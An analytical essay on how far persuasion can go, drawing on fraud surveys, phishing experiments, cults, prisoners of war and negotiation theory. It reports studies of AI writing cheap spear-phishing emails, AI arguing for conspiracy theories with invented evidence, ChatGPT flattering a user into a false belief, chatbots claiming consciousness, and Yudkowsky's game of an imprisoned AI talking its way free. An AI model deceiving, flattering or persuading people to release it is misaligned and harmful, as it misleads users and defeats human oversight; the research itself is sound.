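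### Famous con artists

Suppose 1,000 swindlers each try five bluffs, and every bluff has a 50% chance of working. About 31 of them (1,000 × (½)^5) will succeed all five times. They will look like masters of persuasion even though they are no better than the rest. People write books about them, not about the swindlers who gave up after their first failure.

Famous cases could also make peak human performance look lower than it is. We mostly hear about con artists who got caught, and the most skilful may have left victims who never realised what had happened. Estimates based on famous cases could therefore be either too high or too low.

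Some of the famous successes may never have happened. Frank Abagnale's autobiography, which Steven Spielberg filmed as *Catch Me if You Can*, describes how he passed himself off as an airline pilot, a doctor and a lawyer while the FBI chased him. In 2020 the author Alan Logan published a book about a different con man, whose career he had been able to verify, and readers kept comparing the man to Abagnale. Logan then checked Abagnale's story against public records and newspaper clippings. "Nothing was adding up, nothing was verifiable," he says in WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?*

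According to The Irish World, Logan's book *The Greatest Hoax on Earth* presents evidence that Abagnale was in prison at times when he claimed to be carrying out his famous cons. *he has been debunked before*, an article that draws on the book, points out that others had already debunked the story, but many journalists reprinted it without checking.

If Logan is right, Abagnale did persuade millions of people to believe his life story. But they risked no more than the price of a cinema ticket by believing it, so we can't infer how often a stranger in a pilot's uniform could talk his way past someone whose job was to check.

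### Counting the people who refused

Surveys of fraud targets include failed attempts. In *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged without losing money and 23% had lost money. So 43% of those who engaged lost money.

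Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission give a similar figure. In 2018, 25% of the fraud complaints it received came from people who had lost money (about 372,000, compared with 1.1 million from people who had not).

Neither figure is a success rate per contact. Hardly anyone who deletes a scam email reports it, so the true rate must be far lower. But some victims are too embarrassed to report a loss, and others never notice the theft. DeLiema and colleagues cite earlier research that found roughly one in ten American adults is a victim of fraud each year, but nobody knows how many attempts scammers make to reach that number.

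The rates also varied greatly with the type of scam.

| Type of scam | Engaged | Lost money | Share of those engaged who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchase | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Tech support | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| Employment | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Phishing | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| Tax collection | 15% | 3% | 20% |

This doesn't mean that people who run fake online shops are the best persuaders, because their customers had already decided to buy something and expected to pay for it. Someone who pretends to be a tax collector has to convince people that they owe money and then persuade them to pay it.

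Some of the resistance came from people other than the target, so a fraudster may persuade the target completely and still fail. A fifth of those who engaged reported that an organisation, such as a bank, had tried to stop the scam, and about half of this group avoided losing money. People who had nobody to discuss the offer with were more likely to lose money.

Knowing about a scam seemed to help too. Only 9% of people who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. But the two groups were different people facing different scams, and those who follow news about fraud may be more careful in general.

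### Why a fraudster might choose an unbelievable story

Low success rates don't necessarily show that targets are hard to persuade, because fraudsters may prefer a method that persuades fewer people. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument about scam emails that offer a share of an African fortune. In a catalogue of scam emails he examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country, according to Now I Know's *Why Do Nigerian Email Scammers Still Claim to Be From Nigeria?* Naming Nigeria seems odd, since almost everyone has heard of Nigerian scams.

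*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that a ridiculous story saves the fraudster time. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who answers needs a long personal correspondence, and many of these people eventually realise what is going on and drop out. The ridiculous story puts most of them off at the start, so the few who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

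In an example with invented numbers, a fraudster can send a million people either a believable story or a far-fetched one, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Believable story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who eventually pay | 20 | 10 |
| Income | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of replies at $50 each | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit | −$10,000 | $15,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 | $39,000 | $19,900 |

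The believable story persuades twice as many people but loses money, so a sensible fraudster tells the far-fetched one. An observer would then see ten successes in a million attempts, although at least 20 of the million people would have paid after hearing the believable story.

The believable story brings in an extra $20,000 from an extra 900 replies, so it becomes the better choice when a reply costs less than about $22 to handle. If an AI could handle replies for a dollar each, it would be worth trying to fool people whom human fraudsters now ignore, and fraud would increase even if the AI were no more persuasive than the humans.

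Herley gives a general rule for when it pays to pursue everybody. If a share *d* of people would pay, each of them brings a net gain of *G*, and each failed attempt costs *C*, then the fraudster makes a profit by pursuing everyone only if

d > C ÷ (G + C).

If 1% of people would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only when the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the fraudster has to guess who the good prospects are and pursue only them. In one of Herley's examples, the fraudster can tell a good prospect from a bad one 90% of the time. Unless pursuing everyone is profitable, even this fraudster does best by pursuing no more than 82% of the people who would pay. If pursuing even the most promising 1% of the population would lose money, the figure drops to about 5%, and the other 95% never have to resist an attempt.

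The rarer good prospects are, the more selective a fraudster has to be about whom to pursue. In Herley's model, a tenfold fall in the share of people who would pay can cut the number of victims by a factor of a thousand, even if the fraudster is as good as before at telling good prospects from bad. Fraudsters also have to pursue many people to learn who is worth pursuing, which is unprofitable when victims are rare. The number of victims is therefore a poor guide to how many people a fraudster could have fooled.

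Herley's paper models what would be profitable, but fraudsters may name Nigeria for more ordinary reasons, such as copying emails that worked for someone else. A post about the paper on the security blog flyingpenguin cites earlier research that found the victims were mainly well-educated people, such as professors, doctors and lawyers. However, a lawyer can still be credulous about one particular story, and people with savings are better targets.

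*How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* (2015) reports that these scams were becoming more targeted, which made them believable to more people and increased their yield. This trend counts against the idea that fraudsters always prefer implausible stories, but it is consistent with Herley's model, in which the best story depends on how much it costs to handle replies and how much victims are worth.

Romance scams provide more direct evidence of filtering. In these scams, a fraudster builds a relationship by text over weeks or months before asking the target to invest. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal gangs run the scams, mostly with coerced labour. The insiders said that workers soon dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. Some of those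 people might have given in after another month of attention, but the gangs preferred to spend that time on easier targets.

### AI and human phishing emails

Researchers can avoid the filtering problem by deciding who gets which message. Most who do this have studied phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy in an email to get people to click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing also uses information about the individual recipient.

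In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, to four groups. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails but didn't know the researchers would record their clicks.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
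| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a human checking and editing | 56% |

The AI and the experts tied, but with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for everyone in their group, while the AI looked up each person and wrote to them individually. When the researchers did that work by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person, while the AI did it for about four cents.

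AI seems to have caught up quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails that people designed with an expert method got clicks from 69–79% of recipients, while GPT-4's got 30–44%. The experts' rate was lower in a second experiment, but that doesn't mean that experts got worse, because the two experiments used different emails and different people.

A much larger experiment had a less favorable result for AI. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested 7,741 employees as part of a German university's security training. Some received a generic email, others a personalized one written by AI, and 100 a personalized one written by a senior researcher who knew a lot about phishing.

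| Email | Delivered | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personal, by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personal, by a human | 99 | 24.2% |

Personalising AI's emails helped less than it first appears. Everyone who got a personalised email had some information about them online, while most of those who got a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online, and roughly 5–7% of them clicked. On this fairer comparison, personalising the email less than doubled AI's click rate.

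The human's lead over AI is more impressive, since both had the same kind of information about their targets and used the same invented senders. The human spent only five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing the message. Even allowing for the small sample, the human's true rate was probably at least 16%. So the highest possible success rate with these employees was well above the AI's 10%, and the AI fell short because of its own weaknesses.

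One likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues used small models that could run on their own computer, whereas Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of its time. The small models also did worse when they had more information about a person. About 12% of people with a little or a moderate amount of information online clicked on the AI's email, but only about 6% of those with the most did. The researchers found that models given a lot of information tended to paraphrase and stray from the facts about the person, which made the emails less personal.

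One researcher working for seven minutes per target is unlikely to have reached peak human performance, let alone the highest success rate possible. The employees had also been warned that a phishing exercise was coming. It is therefore hard to see why Czybik and colleagues describe the human result as an upper bound for better models.

AI's lower success rate may not matter to a criminal. At three cents an email and ten emails per click, each click costs about 30 cents. The human needed about four emails, or 29 minutes, per click, which would cost about $14.50 at $30 an hour. That is nearly 50 times as much, so a criminal who mainly wants clicks would choose the AI. The criminal's record would then show a 10% success rate, even though the same people click 24% of the time when a human writes to them.

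### How much depends on the message

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that different phishing messages produced quite different results at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. If recipients' resistance were the main limit, the results should have been fairly similar. Over eight months, the organisation sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from ten messages. Each employee's randomly assigned group determined the order of the messages.

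The least effective message got clicks from 1.8% of recipients and the most effective from 30.8%. Two messages on similar themes got 7.6% and 30.8%. Someone who saw only the click rate for the weakest message might have concluded that these employees were almost impossible to fool.

Rozema and Davis (2025) found a similar pattern among about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology firm. They clicked more often on messages that a standard scale rated as harder to recognise as phishing.

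At UC San Diego Health, the choice of message affected click rates much more than training did. Four-fifths of the staff were in groups that saw training material whenever they clicked, and the rest saw only an error page. The trained groups' click rate averaged only 1.7 points lower. This makes it less likely that knowledge alone explains the large gap in the Better Business Bureau survey between people who had heard of a scam and people who hadn't. However, few employees spent long on the training, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds.

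Still, even the best message failed with 69% of recipients. Some of these people may not have opened the email or had time to deal with it, rather than resisting the message. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, 41 of the 101 volunteers neither clicked nor claimed their $5 reward within a week, so many of them may not have been reading their email.

The range from 1.8% to 30.8% is good evidence that a typical phishing message falls far short of what is possible. It is weaker evidence about how far the best humans could be surpassed, because people can already write the message that gets 30.8%. To measure that, researchers would need to see whether the rates for the best emails by many skilled people clustered near 30%.

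### One attempt and many

The chance of fooling someone in one attempt can be much lower than the chance of fooling them eventually. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that a person resists eight attempts is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%.

But if the 10% are always the same people, further attempts achieve nothing.

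| Number of attempts | Everyone has a 10% chance each time | The same 10% always fall for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

The employees at UC San Diego Health were much closer to the first case. In the first month, 9.7% of them clicked, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Only 3.5% had clicked four times or more.

Some messages were more effective than others, so the increase wasn't due to repetition alone. Most employees resisted most of the messages, but 56% clicked at least once. If all employees had been equally easy to fool, about 65% would have done so, given the click rates of the messages they received. The difference suggests that some people were more vulnerable than others, but not that a small credulous minority did most of the clicking.

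This weakens the case that the target sets a firm limit on how well small requests like these can work. Whether someone clicked seems to have depended a good deal on the message and perhaps on how busy they were that day, and a persistent attacker can wait for a better combination of the two. An attacker who needs only one victim can also try many people. With a 1% chance per person, the chance of fooling at least one of 100 employees is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

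The calculation works less well for a con artist who must ask the same person repeatedly. An employee who ignored one simulated email heard nothing more about it and had no reason to connect it with the next. Someone who has just refused to lend money to a new acquaintance will be warier if the acquaintance asks again. Clicking a link takes a second and seems harmless, so we also can't assume that 56% of these employees would eventually have given away something important.

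### A week of conversation

Romance scams require much more from the target than a click and give the fraudster more time to work. Gressel and colleagues simulated the trust-building stage in an experiment with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Each volunteer spent a week texting two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes a day. The volunteers thought the study was about online relationships and didn't know that one acquaintance was an AI. All the conversations were platonic.

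On the seventh day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers did so for the AI and four did so for the human. Volunteers also rated the AI higher on trust, by more than chance would easily explain. They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive".

The difference in installations is six people, which could be due to chance in such a small group. The AI and the human also recommended different apps, and some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app. Ten of the 32 people who began the study dropped out before the end.

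The human partners were a weak benchmark too. They worked at the university and had six hours of training, so they had neither the experience of real scammers nor the same pressure to succeed. An AI that did better than them isn't necessarily close to the best human fraudsters.

Even so, the AI succeeded without the long, instant messages that the AI in the contest with expert debaters had relied on. The researchers had it write 10 to 30 words at a time and wait before answering. Volunteers praised it as a good listener, so its constant attention may have helped instead. If so, its advantage was partly patience, which Narayanan and Kapoor suggest they might discount.

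The gangs seem to think that skill matters most at the end of a scam. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, and such workers passed promising targets to senior specialists, who obtained the money. All 34 insiders asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT every day, for tasks such as translating and drafting replies. But none described an AI that ran a whole scam, and insiders considered the final stage too important to leave to AI. They also said coerced workers were still cheaper than paying for AI, so the gangs' reluctance to automate the earlier stages isn't evidence that AI would do them badly.

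Nobody has compared AI with those specialists. The experiment's substitute for the final stage was a request to install a free app, and more than half of the volunteers refused even that small request when the AI made it. A week is also short compared with the months a real romance scam can take or the years a cult can spend on a member.

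## How far deep beliefs and loyalties can be moved

Cult members have given up careers and families for a leader, and some have died for one. We can't infer how often influence that strong is possible, or on whom it works, from an average shift of seven or fourteen points on a survey. The best evidence comes from attempts to change firmly held beliefs, and from groups and governments that had months or years to influence someone.

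### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories as meeting a need, such as the need to feel certain or special. If they are right, facts should do little to change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in three exchanges, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something else.

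In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points further than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 100, or about a fifth of people's initial belief. In the second, it fell 12.3 points further. The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the belief was returning.

That is surprising, because the policy opinions in the contest between AI and human experts had mostly drifted back within months. One possible reason is that a rebuttal gives people something specific to remember. If you believed that the World Trade Center must have been blown up because burning fuel can't melt steel, and you learn that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, you can't easily go back to the old argument.

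Some people moved much further than others. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. But crossing the midpoint may only mean becoming unsure, as when someone drops from 60 to 45. Among people who rated the theory as extremely important to how they saw the world, the effect was only 5.8 points, and could be anywhere from almost zero to 11. So the beliefs that mattered most to people probably did move, but they moved least, as expected if the target sets the limit.

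These figures come from the original paper, which had errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, warned that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released that September, cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

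The method even works on some beliefs tied to prejudice. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced such beliefs in an experiment with 1,224 Americans. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the effect is similar when people think they are talking to a person, so they don't seem to be deferring to a machine.

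The amount of good evidence available may matter more. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tried the method in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), within days of the shooting of Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, when investigators had released few facts. Belief fell by only about seven points each time. The participants and procedures differed from those in the earlier experiments, so the lack of facts may not fully explain the smaller drop.

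### Talking people into them

AI can also make people believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers allowed the models to lie, except in the test of a truthful model.

| Model | Average shift when arguing for the theory | Average shift when arguing against it |
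|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |

Claude raised belief in the theory by 23 points, which is a very large effect for one conversation. If people started at around 55, as they did in the first experiment, they could rise by at most 45 points, and Claude moved them about half that distance. GPT-5.2 was an exception. It usually refused to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

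These results count against Hugo Mercier's view that people are good at rejecting false messages. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as persuasive for the theories as against them, although fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. People also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. But the largest changes were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

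The new beliefs were also easy to remove. One person began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o invented evidence for this, the person's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. On average, people in the first experiment ended up 5.8 points less confident than they had started. A belief that someone adopts and drops within twenty minutes is very different from loyalty that survives years of argument with worried parents.

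People were also reluctant to act on their new beliefs. Researchers asked them to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After Claude argued for a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by about nine percentage points, which could have been due to chance. After models argued against a theory, that share fell by 24 points.

All these people had been unsure to begin with, so the experiments don't show that AI could persuade someone who thinks a theory is ridiculous. Nobody has tested how well the induced beliefs would last if the model kept bringing them up for a year.

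### How many guests became Moonies

Cults try to influence their members repeatedly. In the 1970s the Unification Church had a reputation for brainwashing. Its members were called Moonies, after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. Its Western recruits were mostly young, middle-class and well educated. They sold flowers on the street for long hours and married people they had just met. Some parents paid thousands of dollars to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed", which meant locking them up until they renounced the faith.

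For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential Moonie workshops in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% did not join, despite the pressure to do so, and that most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. A review in The Spectator (1984) puts the share who were still full-time members after two years at 4%. An American psychologist who studied 104 potential recruits around the same time got similar results.

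Barker concluded that the techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". Opponents of cults, looking at the same numbers, think it remarkable that a brief workshop could lead 4% of its guests to give up their former lives, when only about 1% of the audience at a Billy Graham rally came forward to commit to Christianity, and those who did went home to their jobs afterward.

Both readings can be right. A method that fails with 96% of people might still have a powerful effect on the other 4%. But the 4% figure doesn't measure that effect, because the study had no control group of similar people whom the church had not approached. Some who joined may have been looking for a cause and would soon have found another. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) thinks the movement offered recruits something they felt was missing from their lives, and that its religious teaching attracted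 many of them.

*Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) reports that psychological tests have found little evidence that the recruits were weak people whom anyone could have manipulated. That makes it hard to pick out in advance the few guests who will stay.

Longer exposure didn't guarantee loyalty either. Barker later found that a large majority of the first members born into the church had left it, although they had grown up with its teaching. Deprogramming was also unreliable. Deprogrammers controlled where their captives slept and whom they spoke to, yet many captives went back to the movement more fanatical than before.

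### Prisoners of war

Prisoners of war provide a different kind of evidence because, unlike workshop guests, they didn't choose to take part. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean forces held thousands of Americans in camps and tried to win them over to communism. The public was shocked when 21 of these prisoners refused to go home in 1953 and early 1954, and many people concluded that the Chinese had invented a way to control minds.

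But few of the prisoners seem to have changed their loyalties. Of 7,190 Americans captured, 4,428 survived, according to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's *POW* (1955). The 21 who stayed were about one in 210 of the survivors. The committee found that at most 192, or one in 23 survivors, could be charged with serious offences against their comrades or their country. Even these offences do not necessarily show a change of belief, since a starving man may inform on a friend just to get food.

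The committee wanted to reassure the public, and its count leaves out minor cooperation. Staying behind is also a very demanding test of conversion, since a prisoner could come to admire communism and still want to see his family. Even so, captors who controlled the prisoners' food, sleep and news for as long as three years got very few of them to change sides.

The Chinese soldiers held in United Nations camps seem to show the opposite. Two-thirds of the approximately 21,000 prisoners went to Taiwan, which China's defeated Nationalist government ruled, instead of returning home. Only two of the roughly 14,000 who went were Taiwanese, according to Chang's *The Hijacked War*. As a persuasion experiment, this would be one of the most successful in history.

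But many of these men had fought for the Nationalists before the communists took over their units, so they had less loyalty to the communists to begin with. Anti-communist prisoners also ran many of the compounds and beat men who wanted to go home. Before the final release, 440 prisoners who had refused to return to China changed their minds. The two-thirds figure therefore combines real conviction, old loyalties and fear, in proportions that are now hard to work out.

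### The CIA's search for mind control

Fear of communist brainwashing helped lead the CIA to look for its own methods. Under a programme called MKUltra, which began in 1953, it paid for experiments with LSD, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation, often on people who had not consented. The agency destroyed most of the files in 1973. The surviving ones describe ways to confuse people, frighten them and damage their memories, but no reliable way to make someone obey or change sides.

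This is good evidence against an easy method of mind control, since the researchers had plenty of money and few scruples. It is weaker evidence about the limits of conversation, because the CIA was mostly looking for shortcuts, such as a truth drug, rather than testing what a brilliant talker could do with one person over several years.

### What selection and isolation contribute

A cult leader's followers are the people who remain after almost everyone else has declined or left. Suppose recruiters stop 100,000 people in the street and 1% of them agree to attend a workshop. If the guests then behave like those in Barker's study, the numbers are roughly these:

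| Stage | People | Share of those approached |
|---|---|---|
| Approached in the street | 100,000 | 100% |
| Attend a workshop | 1,000 | 1% |
| Join for more than a week | 100 | 0.1% |
| Still full-time members two years later | 40 | 0.04% |

If the leader had to convert one particular person from the original crowd, the chance of success would be about 1 in 2,500, though a visitor who met only the 40 members might think the leader irresistible. Fraudsters filter for credulous victims in much the same way, but a cult also has to keep the people it finds.

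Isolation helps a group win and keep a recruit's loyalty. A recruit who lives with the group hears fewer objections from friends and depends on other members for company and approval. Leaving is also harder for someone who has given up a job and a flat and has nowhere obvious to go. Some sociologists think that brainwashing, if it exists, is mainly a way to keep members rather than to recruit them. Small obstacles can also make it harder to leave. When a guest at one American workshop insisted on leaving, the taxi the hosts had promised to call never came, and then the guest's backpack disappeared.

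None of this requires much skill at persuasion. A mediocre speaker on a remote farm might keep more followers than a gifted one in a city where they could ring their parents every evening. To separate the effect of the leader's skill from that of the setting, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the other fixed, which no ethics committee would allow.

The worst case on record combined all of these influences. In November 1978, more than 900 members of the People's Temple died at Jonestown, their settlement in the jungle of Guyana, after their leader, Jim Jones, told them to take poison. Barker notes that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17 and that several people were shot as they tried to escape. The community had rehearsed the act several times. Jones therefore persuaded fewer than 900 people to kill themselves, but probably still a large number of adults, which is far beyond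 anything seen in a laboratory.

Jonestown shows that some people can be persuaded to kill themselves. But the people Jim Jones persuaded had chosen to follow him, and many had spent years in his church before they moved to the jungle with him. Jonestown gives us no reason to think that he could have done the same to a sceptical neighbour, or to the congressman who came to investigate him and was murdered by his followers.

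### Chatbots and delusions

A chatbot can now give one person more attention than a cult recruiter could. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT. According to the *New York Times*, he came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened the security of the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him that it was. He gave up the belief after consulting a different chatbot.

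It is hard to tell how common such cases are. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15% sent messages that suggested they might be planning suicide. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, though the groups may overlap.

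These figures describe ChatGPT's users but don't show how it affects them. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service with 800 million users would have many experiencing psychosis even if it had no effect on anyone's mind. To learn whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

Studies of real conversations published in 2026 provide a little evidence. In one, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a far-fetched belief. Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of risk more highly than others, so training models only to please people might make the problem worse.

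A Stanford-led team examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots claimed to be conscious, or declared romantic feelings, much more often in longer conversations. These claims may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbots to make them. Since the team studied only people who reported harm, the results can't show how many others had similar conversations without being harmed.

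A chatbot that has very little power over most people can still do terrible harm to a vulnerable person. Someone close to a manic episode may need only encouragement, which an ordinary model can supply by agreeing too readily. Brooks's case suggests that people without a diagnosis are also at risk, but ChatGPT built on ideas he had brought to the conversation. Persuading him to believe something else would have been much harder.

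### Influence over a chosen person

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could persuade a chosen person to release it. He played an imprisoned AI in text chats with volunteers who were confident they would never let it out. In three of five games, the volunteer let him out. This is weak evidence because he kept the conversations secret, the volunteers had selected themselves, and they were freeing an imaginary AI with at most a few thousand dollars at stake.

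The limit on influence is clearly very high for some people after long exposure. Nobody has found a method that comes close to that limit with most people, and the captors in Korea, who couldn't choose whom they captured, did far worse than cult leaders who kept only the willing. But no one has given a highly skilled persuader, human or AI, a year of daily conversation with people picked at random. The low success rates might therefore mean that most people hold their loyalties firmly, or only that the attempts to change them have been crude.

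## Negotiation and the limits set by the other side's alternatives

To reach a deal, a negotiator only needs the other side to prefer it to walking away, and this doesn't require changing anyone's loyalties. Part of the limit on what a negotiator can achieve is therefore easy to calculate.

Suppose a man is selling a bicycle. A shop has offered him £60 for it, so he will take no less. The buyer can get a similar bicycle elsewhere for £100, so she will pay no more. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to £40. At £80, each gains £20. Even the most skilful seller can't get more than £100 unless something changes the buyer's limit.

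If a buyer will pay up to £100 for a bicycle and the seller will accept no less than £60, a seller who usually settles at £80 can gain at most another £20 through more skilful bargaining. Better alternatives for the buyer would shrink that gain. If she sees a similar bicycle for £65 in another shop, they have only £5 to divide, so bargaining skill is worth very little.

### Enlarging the total

Most negotiations cover more than price, so a good negotiator can increase the total value of the deal as well as take a bigger share of it. Suppose the seller of a bicycle wants to keep it for another two weeks to avoid spending £15 on buses, and waiting would cost the buyer only £5 in inconvenience. Delaying the handover would then leave the two of them £10 better off in total.

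| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80, handover today | £20 | £20 | £40 |
| £95, handover today | £35 | £5 | £40 |
| £80, handover in two weeks | £35 | £15 | £50 |
| £70, handover in two weeks | £25 | £25 | £50 |

A seller who pushes hard for £95 today gains £35. He could gain just as much by asking for £80 and two more weeks, and the buyer would have more reason to agree.

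People often miss such trades. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites Thompson and Hrebec's analysis of 32 studies, which found that in one in five agreements, both sides wanted the same thing on some issue but failed to agree on it.

One reason is that people hide what they want. A buyer who admits she needs a bicycle by Friday gives the seller a reason to hold out for more. Yang and Nyarko also describe an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred for a project. That location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, but only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, when doing so could have driven down the price. After the auction set the price, 94% of winners recommended it.

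### Deals that fail because of secrecy

Secrecy can also prevent a deal. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know their own limit but only the range in which the other's might lie. They proved that if the two ranges overlap and both sides are free to walk away, no set of bargaining rules can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both, unless an outsider pays them to take part.

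Some deals that would benefit both sides fail because both gain by exaggerating. A seller who would take £60 but claims to need £65 gets a better price if the deal goes through, and only sometimes loses the deal. The buyer has the same incentive to understate what she would pay.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's main example, each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, say from £0 to £100. Both name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two, and otherwise they don't trade. If each side responds as well as it can to the other's strategy, they may settle on these rules:

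seller's price = ⅔ × seller's limit + £25

buyer's price = ⅔ × buyer's limit + £8.33

If the seller will accept no less than £60 and the buyer will pay no more than £100, the seller names £65, the buyer names £75, and they trade at £70. If the buyer's limit is £80 instead, she names about £62 and there is no deal, although a trade would have gained them £20 in total. Under these rules, people trade only when the buyer's limit is at least £25 above the seller's. No other procedure does better on average. About 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

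Inferring the other side's limit more accurately would help here. Suppose the seller with a limit of £60 can make one final offer to each buyer and knows only that her limit is somewhere between £0 and £100. His best price is £80, which one buyer in five will accept, so he gains an average of £4 per buyer. If he knew each buyer's limit exactly, he would sell to the 40% who would pay more than £60 and charge each of them almost her maximum. In this case, even perfect knowledge of buyers' limits would only double his average gain to £8, and only if buyers believed that his offer was final.

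In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) studied about 265,000 negotiations between professionals at American wholesale used-car auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks. About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The failures cost the two sides 12–23% of the gains they could have made.

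Private information explains little of this loss. With the best possible procedure, private information alone would have cost only $9–59 per negotiation. These experienced traders fell short of that calculated ceiling by $377–1,123 for dealers' cars and $223–834 for cars from large institutions. However, the best procedure may be unrealistic, since it could require complicated rules and assumes that everyone knows the range of values the others might have. An AI that bargained for only one side would also need the other side's cooperation to recover most of the loss.

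### Refusing a profitable offer

People sometimes refuse a deal that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, an economics experiment, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept £1 out of £100. In practice, most people offer 40–50%, and about half of those offered less than 20% turn it down.

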